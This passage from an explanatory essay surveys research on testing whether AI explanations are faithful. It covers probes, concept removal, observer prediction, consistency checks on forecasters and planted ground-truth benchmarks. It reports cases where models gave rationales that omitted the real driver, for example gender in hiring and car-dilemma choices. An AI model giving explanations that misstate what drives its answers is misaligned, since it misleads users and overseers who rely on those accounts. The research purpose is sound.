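Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on the 8-billion-parameter model's activations to predict whether its answer would turn out to be correct. One probe was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 4.4 percentage points rather than 9.3. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, its answers were right only 70% of the time. The probe and the stated probabilities were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

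The researchers then applied a similar probe to all 1,792 cases from the two article experiments. Shifts in the probe's reading had a rank correlation of 0.565 with shifts in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. Even in the 107 cases where the forecast moved and the reasoning did not, the probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the probe as a lie detector.

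That description claims too much. The probe and the stated probability both estimate how likely the answer is to be right, so it is not surprising that they move together. Text similarity doesn't estimate this, which makes comparing 0.565 with 0.215 unfair. Also, only the higher figure includes the false articles.

More importantly, the probe gives only one number for the whole forecast, so it can show that the model's confidence fell but not which article caused the drop. Detecting an unfaithful rationale would require a probe that measures how much each article contributes to the forecast, and researchers would have to check those measurements by removing the articles and seeing how the forecast changes.

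### Which driver the explanation leaves out

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a method that identifies factors that influence a model's answer but are missing from its explanation, though they tested it on models that are now old and on questions other than forecasts. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and still chose the woman 70% of the time after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

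Their method uses a second language model to list the concepts in a question and to rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version and measure the concept's effect:

effect = Σ *p*′ × ln(*p*′ / *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of an answer to the original question, *p*′ is its probability after the change, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The effect is zero if the probabilities stay the same. If two answers start at 50% each and move to 80% and 20%, the effect is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4) = 0.19.

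The researchers then check whether the concepts with the largest effects are the ones that the explanations cite most often. These are Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results for three concepts in a medical exam question about a patient who had collapsed:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
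| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The concept with the largest effect never appeared in the explanations. Across 30 medical questions, the correlation between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cited it was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These estimates are very uncertain (Claude's could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59), so the ranking of the models means little.

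For event forecasts, researchers could treat each news article as a concept. They would remove it, measure the effect on the forecast over many more than three runs, and count how often the reasoning cites it. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated, and news articles about the same event are usually correlated.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

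Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. They reasoned that someone who reads a faithful explanation should be better at predicting what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
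2. An observer, which is another language model, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation. It predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient.
3. The observer makes the prediction again with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the question about the similar patient, and the researchers score both predictions.

The similar patients are real records that differ from the original in at most two features. The other tasks included predicting people's incomes, predicting which employees would leave a company, and choosing whom a self-driving car should spare. There were 7,000 pairs of cases and five observers.

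Observers can often guess the answer without an explanation, so the researchers measure the improvement as a share of what was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer predicts 100 answers and gets 70 right without explanations and 79 right with them. The explanations fixed 9 of 30 mistakes, a normalised gain of 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations misled the observer. For GPT-5.2, the observer's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a normalised gain of 34.7%. Gains across the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%.

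Any sensible discussion of a case might help an observer, whether or not it describes the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. It fell in all five families, which they take as evidence that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

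The drop is real but small, since about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation. If the two models rely on the same features, the other model's explanation may be faithful too. But the test then gives little evidence that a model is reporting on its own computation rather than giving the reasons any competent model would give.

Part of the gain comes from fewer false predictions that the answer would change. Without explanations, observers predicted a change in 17–39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, they did so in 12–20%.

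The average doesn't show how badly some explanations failed. For the ten models the researchers list, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. The gain on these dilemmas was only 6%, compared with 43% on predicting diabetes.

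### How both findings can hold

An explanation can leave out an important driver and still help an observer predict how a forecast will change. Suppose a forecast depends equally on three articles and the rationale mentions two of them. An observer predicts whether the forecast will rise or fall in 90 altered cases, 30 for each article. Guessing gives 45 right answers. With the rationale, the observer gets all 60 cases right for the two articles it mentions and 15 of 30 for the third, or 75 in total. The normalised gain is (75 − 45) / (90 − 45) = 67%, even though the rationale omits a third of what the forecast depends on. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured are much smaller, so omissions like those in the article experiment could easily occur alongside them.

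The two studies also examined different kinds of text. Sarfati and colleagues analysed the reasoning a model writes before it answers, while Mayne and colleagues mainly tested short explanations written for the user. Mayne and colleagues also compared the two for the Qwen 3 models and found that the explanations helped observers more. The reasoning was over five times as long, so observers may have had trouble finding the important parts.

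Model size is probably not the main reason for the different results. Eternis built its smaller forecaster from Qwen3-8B, and Mayne and colleagues measured a gain of 29% for that model, about the same as for Claude Opus 4.5. The extra training may have changed the forecaster's explanations. The tasks are also very different, since a patient's record has a short list of labelled features, while a news article can affect a forecast in ways that are hard to put into words.

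An explanation can predict most of a model's forecasts and still be wrong about what drives them. In the earlier example of the two indicators, an explanation that wrongly named bank lending would still have predicted 95 of 100 forecasts. Mayne and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing cases that differ in only one or two features, which separates correlated features more often than a random sample would. For event forecasts, an observer could read the rationale and predict how the forecast would change if a particular article were missing. This test would be most informative in cases where two likely drivers point in opposite directions.

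### Whether the tests suit language models

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations that language models write about themselves. They give three reasons:

- The same prompt can produce different answers and different explanations, so a single run proves little.
- Small changes that don't affect the meaning, such as removing a comma, can change the answer. A change after an edit may therefore have nothing to do with the content that the researchers removed.
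- A model may ignore the information in the prompt and answer from what it learned in training. Edited text may also look unnatural and cause unusual behaviour.

The first two objections are good reasons to add controls. Researchers can run each prompt many times and compare the effect of removing an article with the effect of rewording it. The third objection is weaker than it seems. If removing an article that the explanation cites doesn't change the forecast, the model may be answering from memory, but then the explanation is probably unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues make this point themselves. The main exception is when another article supplies the same information.

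They also argue that language models have no access to the processes that produce their answers. In the test by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanations had a small advantage, which is some evidence against at least the strongest form of this claim. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite that study but leave out tests based on predicting a model's behaviour, which they regard as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

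They propose that people evaluate a model's explanation as an argument, much as Ludwig and Mullainathan treated their network's predictions as a source of hypotheses. This works well for some uses of the forecast about colds. For example, a virologist can check how many viruses cause colds and whether a vaccine is likely, regardless of what the 7% forecast depended on.

It works less well for someone who has to decide when to stop relying on the 7% forecast. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. News of a vaccine that works against nearly all the viruses should raise the forecast considerably if it depends on the number of viruses, but may raise it much less if it mostly reflects how rarely ambitious health projects succeed. FutureSearch could test this by running its system many times with and without an invented report of such a vaccine,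 using an equally surprising report about an unrelated disease as a control.

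## Tests that do not wait for the outcome

Nobody can score the forecast about colds until 2040. But researchers can already check whether it agrees with the model's other forecasts, whether the explanation method works on problems with known answers, and whether other things the explanation implies are true.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that two countries will sign a treaty by June and a 25% chance that they will sign it by December of the same year. Signing by June also counts as signing by December, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. At least one of the forecasts is wrong, although the contradiction doesn't show which.

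In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr turned this idea into a general method. They find questions whose true answers must obey a known rule, then check whether a model's answers obey it. They applied the method to the full Leela engine, including its search. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and the last two columns show how often two ratings that should match differed by more than 0.25 or 0.5.

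| Check | Why the ratings should match | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | Direction doesn't matter without pawns or castling. | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | The rating already assumes the best play. | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play a forced move | The player has no other legal move. | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | The game is the same with the colours reversed. | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

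The first row covers 200,000 artificial positions, so 0.09% is about 180 serious contradictions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68%, then at 0% after Black played the move that Leela had recommended. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only three- to sevenfold. A program that looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. An amateur can therefore prove that a superhuman forecaster is badly wrong about some individual cases.

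The method also works where people dispute the right answer. When GPT-3.5 made bail decisions, it denied bail to 78 of 1,560 defendants but granted it to the same defendants when the researchers made their criminal records worse.

GPT-4, now an old model, had more trouble with forecasts. In 11% of cases, its probabilities for an event and its opposite were far from adding up to 100%. In 59% of cases, it seriously violated Bayes' rule, which links the chance of *A* given *B* to the chance of *B* given *A*. Telling it to consider the opposite question first reduced failures on opposites from 11% to 3%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 13% to 17%, and failures on Bayes' rule rose from 59% to 69%.

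### Consistency and accuracy

If a forecaster gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning a US presidential election, a trader can sell it a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a guaranteed profit of this kind to measure inconsistency. For an event with probability *p* and its opposite with probability *q*, their measure is

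*V* = −2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)]

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which is the threshold for failing a check. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 27% of the checks where one event implies another, as in the treaty example.

Consistent models also tended to forecast better. Across all ten types of check, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. But the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores (0.38 and 0.55), so part of the relationship probably reflects general ability.

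Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, which improved its results on the checks they targeted but not reliably on other checks or on accuracy. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of the consistency checks. Improving accuracy to gain consistency may work better, since *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which training on the outcomes of forecasts also reduced contradictions.

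Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on 14 related questions about a stock's next-day return, asking each question in a separate session. They measured inconsistency as the smallest number of points by which each probability must be allowed to move to remove every contradiction. In one example, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 81.67% for the two ranges combined. The combined figure is 3.34 points higher than the sum of the other two, so the contradiction disappears if the first two rise by about 1.11 points each and the combined figure falls by the same amount.

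Average inconsistency ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead. They could measure its inconsistency, which was 0.7 to 0.8 points, without knowing any outcomes.

Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also made this model less consistent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since 95% of its answers to the original prompts were identical in five repeated runs. The remarks apparently influenced the forecasts, though no sensible rationale would include them.

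### Consistency and the explanation

None of these checks involves the explanation. In the example of the two indicators, the model's probabilities could be consistent and based on house prices even if its explanation is about bank lending. Consistent forecasts can also be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

A consistency check can include the explanation if the explanation implies something about other forecasts. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance that a vaccine against nearly all cold viruses will exist by 2040. These two sets of forecasts both agree with an overall 7% chance that colds will become half as common:

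| | With the vaccine | Without it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 60% | 4% | 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 4% = 6.8% |
| Second set | 8% | 7% | 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 7% = 7.05% |

If a model's rationale treats the number of viruses as a major obstacle, the second set would contradict it. The first set would fit the rationale but would not prove it faithful, because the model could have produced both the set and the rationale from the same plausible story.

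### Planting the answer

Another approach is to invent a problem whose true drivers are known, train a model on it, and see whether an explanation method finds them. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, did this for climate forecasts. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid cells, using the correlations between cells in real observations. Then they calculated the outcome to be forecast as a sum:

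*y* = *C*₁(*x*₁) + *C*₂(*x*₂) + … + *C*₄₅₈(*x*₄₅₈)

Each *x* is a cell's departure from its normal temperature, and each *C* is a different function made of straight-line pieces, with *C*(0) = 0. A cell's true contribution is its term in the sum.

They trained a neural network that explained just over 99% of the variation in *y*, then compared its attributions with the true contributions. The four best methods had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. One of these sets each cell to zero in turn and records how the forecast changes. Another method gave every cell's contribution the same sign as the forecast, so in one example it showed the whole Atlantic raising a forecast that the Atlantic in fact lowered.

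The gradient had a correlation of almost zero. It measures how much the forecast responds to a tiny change in a cell, rather than how much the cell contributes to the forecast. Suppose one cell contributes 3*x* and another contributes 0.5*x*, where *x* is how far the cell is above normal in °C. If the first cell is 0.1 °C above normal and the second is 2 °C above, the forecast is six times as sensitive to the first, but the first contributes only 0.3 and the second contributes 1.0. The gradient may describe the network accurately, but reading it as a list of contributions would be a mistake.

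### Whose answer is it?

The planted answer describes the data, but *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network is not guaranteed to use the planted features. Mamalakis and colleagues tried to ensure that theirs did by training it on enough data to copy the formula closely. But when neighbouring cells are strongly correlated, a network can forecast well using the wrong cell.

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, tested how correlated inputs affect attributions by increasing the correlation and training several networks on each data set. Strong correlation could make the attributions vary much more between networks, apparently because the networks had learned different patterns for the same task. Attributions to groups of neighbouring cells varied much less. Comparing attributions across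 several trained networks is therefore a useful warning test for real data, where nobody knows the correct attributions.

*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the problem by building the networks by hand, so that their workings are known too. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, instead derive the right answer from the trained model. In one of their tests, a network identifies artificial birds from their silhouettes. The researchers remove a part, such as the wings, and record the change in the output:

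importance of a part = output for the whole bird − output without that part

The network also trained on birds with missing parts, so these images are familiar to it. This gives a standard for faithfulness that applies even to an inaccurate model. The researchers report significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested.

Like other interventions that change one thing at a time, their standard can miss parts that compensate for each other. Their test on tables of numbers also lowers each input by only a hundredth of its range, so the "right answer" is close to a gradient. This favours the method that did worst in the climate benchmark.

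A planted answer can also show that an explanation is faithful but not correct. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses inputs that are unrelated to the outcome but help the model correct another input. For example, if sunlight warms a thermometer's casing, a model can estimate the air temperature better by subtracting the casing's extra warmth. Even if this extra warmth is unrelated to the air temperature, the model depends on it, so an attribution that gives it credit is faithful. But it would be wrong to conclude that the extra warmth drives the weather. The paper counts such credit as a failure of the explanation methods, which is fair only if their purpose is to find drivers in the world.

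### From known equations to real models

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used equations that are closer to real weather than a sum of separate terms. The Lorenz system is a very simple model of a heated fluid, with three quantities that affect one another:

d*x*/d*t* = *σ*(*y* − *x*), d*y*/d*t* = *x*(*ρ* − *z*) − *y*, d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − *βz*

*σ*, *ρ* and *β* are constants. The researchers trained a network to forecast the system a short time ahead, with an R² of 0.9999. From the equations, they calculated the attributions that three families of explanation methods should produce: gradients, gradients multiplied by the inputs, and contributions relative to a chosen baseline. For all but one unusual method, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for the same family, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with the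 reference for the wrong family.

For six of the seven methods, the explanations matched the equations least where the system was stable, although the network forecast best there. Small errors don't grow much in a stable region, so a network can respond to its inputs in the wrong way and still forecast well. The gradient is calculated exactly from the network, so when it doesn't match the equations, the explanation is still faithful and the network has learned the local physics incorrectly.

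Real weather models have no exact reference, but researchers can compare their gradients with those of physics-based models. Higgs and colleagues describe a comparison for the storm Xynthia, in which an AI model and a physics-based model were sensitive to the same narrow band of moisture. Tian and colleagues (2026) found that GraphCast was about ten times too sensitive to moisture and that its gradients lacked the upstream pattern that physics would suggest.

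Failing a planted test is stronger evidence against a method than passing is in its favor. A method that can't find the drivers in an easy problem probably won't find them in a hard one, but success may depend on features of the test that the real problem lacks. For instance, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree when inputs contribute separately, as in the first climate benchmark, but can disagree when inputs interact. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) adds that there is no general way to define the right explanation for real data in advance, because a network may rely on an unexpected shortcut.

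The test is more informative when the invented problem resembles the real one. Economists could keep the real indicators from the crisis study but replace the crises with invented ones that follow a known rule, such as a crisis occurring after rapid domestic credit growth. They would keep the number of crises and their clustering in time the same, train the same models, and see how often Shapley values identified domestic credit rather than something correlated with it. If they often identified the wrong indicator, the Shapley results for the real crises would deserve little confidence.

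### Early consequences

An explanation usually implies more than the outcome it was meant to explain. Suppose someone says that rapid credit growth will cause a banking crisis because banks are lending to people who can't repay. If that's right, missed payments should rise first in the regions where lending grew fastest, and recent loans should go bad more often than older ones. Economists could check both within months. A rival explanation, that a global slowdown is coming, also implies more missed payments but gives less reason to expect this pattern.

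Suppose there are 20 independent checks. Each has a 90% chance of passing if the explanation is right and a 70% chance if the rival is. If 18 pass and two fail, the evidence favours the explanation by

(0.9 / 0.7)¹⁸ × (0.1 / 0.3)² = 92 × 1/9 ≈ 10 to 1

If these are the only possibilities, someone who began by thinking them equally likely should now give the explanation a 91% chance, and someone who thought the rival nine times as likely should now consider them about equal. Sixteen passes would instead favour the rival by about 1.5 to 1, because we would expect 14 even if the rival were true.

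The result depends heavily on how likely the checks are to pass under the rival. If each has an 80% chance, 18 passes out of 20 favour the explanation by only 2 to 1. If the chance is 90% under both, no number of passes changes the odds. A single check with a 90% chance of passing under the explanation and 10% under the rival favours the explanation by 9 to 1 if it passes, almost as much as the original 20 together. Such a check is worth looking for before running many weak ones.

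Dependence between checks also weakens the evidence. If the 20 checks are really ten pairs that always pass or fail together, 18 passes amount to nine passes and one failure:

(0.9 / 0.7)⁹ × (0.1 / 0.3) ≈ 3 to 1

Shared data can reverse the result. Suppose the 18 passes all come from one survey of borrowers and would have all passed or all failed together, while the two failures come from separate sources. The 18 passes then count as one, and the evidence favours the rival by 7 to 1. Researchers should therefore write down the checks, their probabilities and any shared data before looking at the results. Otherwise they can run 40 checks and report only the 20 most favourable.

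These checks concern the economy, so passing them doesn't show that the forecasting model uses credit growth. Showing that requires intervening on the model.

The table shows what a good result on each test can support. A test marked "neither" can still expose an error.

| Test | Can support | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate prospective forecasts | Neither | The score doesn't involve the explanation. |
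| Logical consistency | Neither | Consistent forecasts can be wrong, and the reasons invented. |
| Planted answer | Neither, for the real model | The real model may work differently from the test model. |
| Probe with a control | Neither | The model may not use the information. |
| Physical balance in altered forecasts | Neither | Later layers may have restored the balance. |
| Comparison with the simplest equally good model | Neither | Both models may use a stand-in for the real cause. |
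| Intervention on inputs or activations | Faithful | The driver may be only a symptom in the world. |
| Removal of a piece of evidence | Faithful | Other evidence may contain the same information. |
| Predicting the model's answers from its explanation | Faithful, in part | A correlated driver may give the same predictions. |
| Early consequences in the world | Correct | An untested rival may imply the same things. |
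| Experiment in the world | Correct | The model may depend on something else. |
| The same change in the model and in the world, with matching effects | Both | The match may fail outside the conditions tested. |
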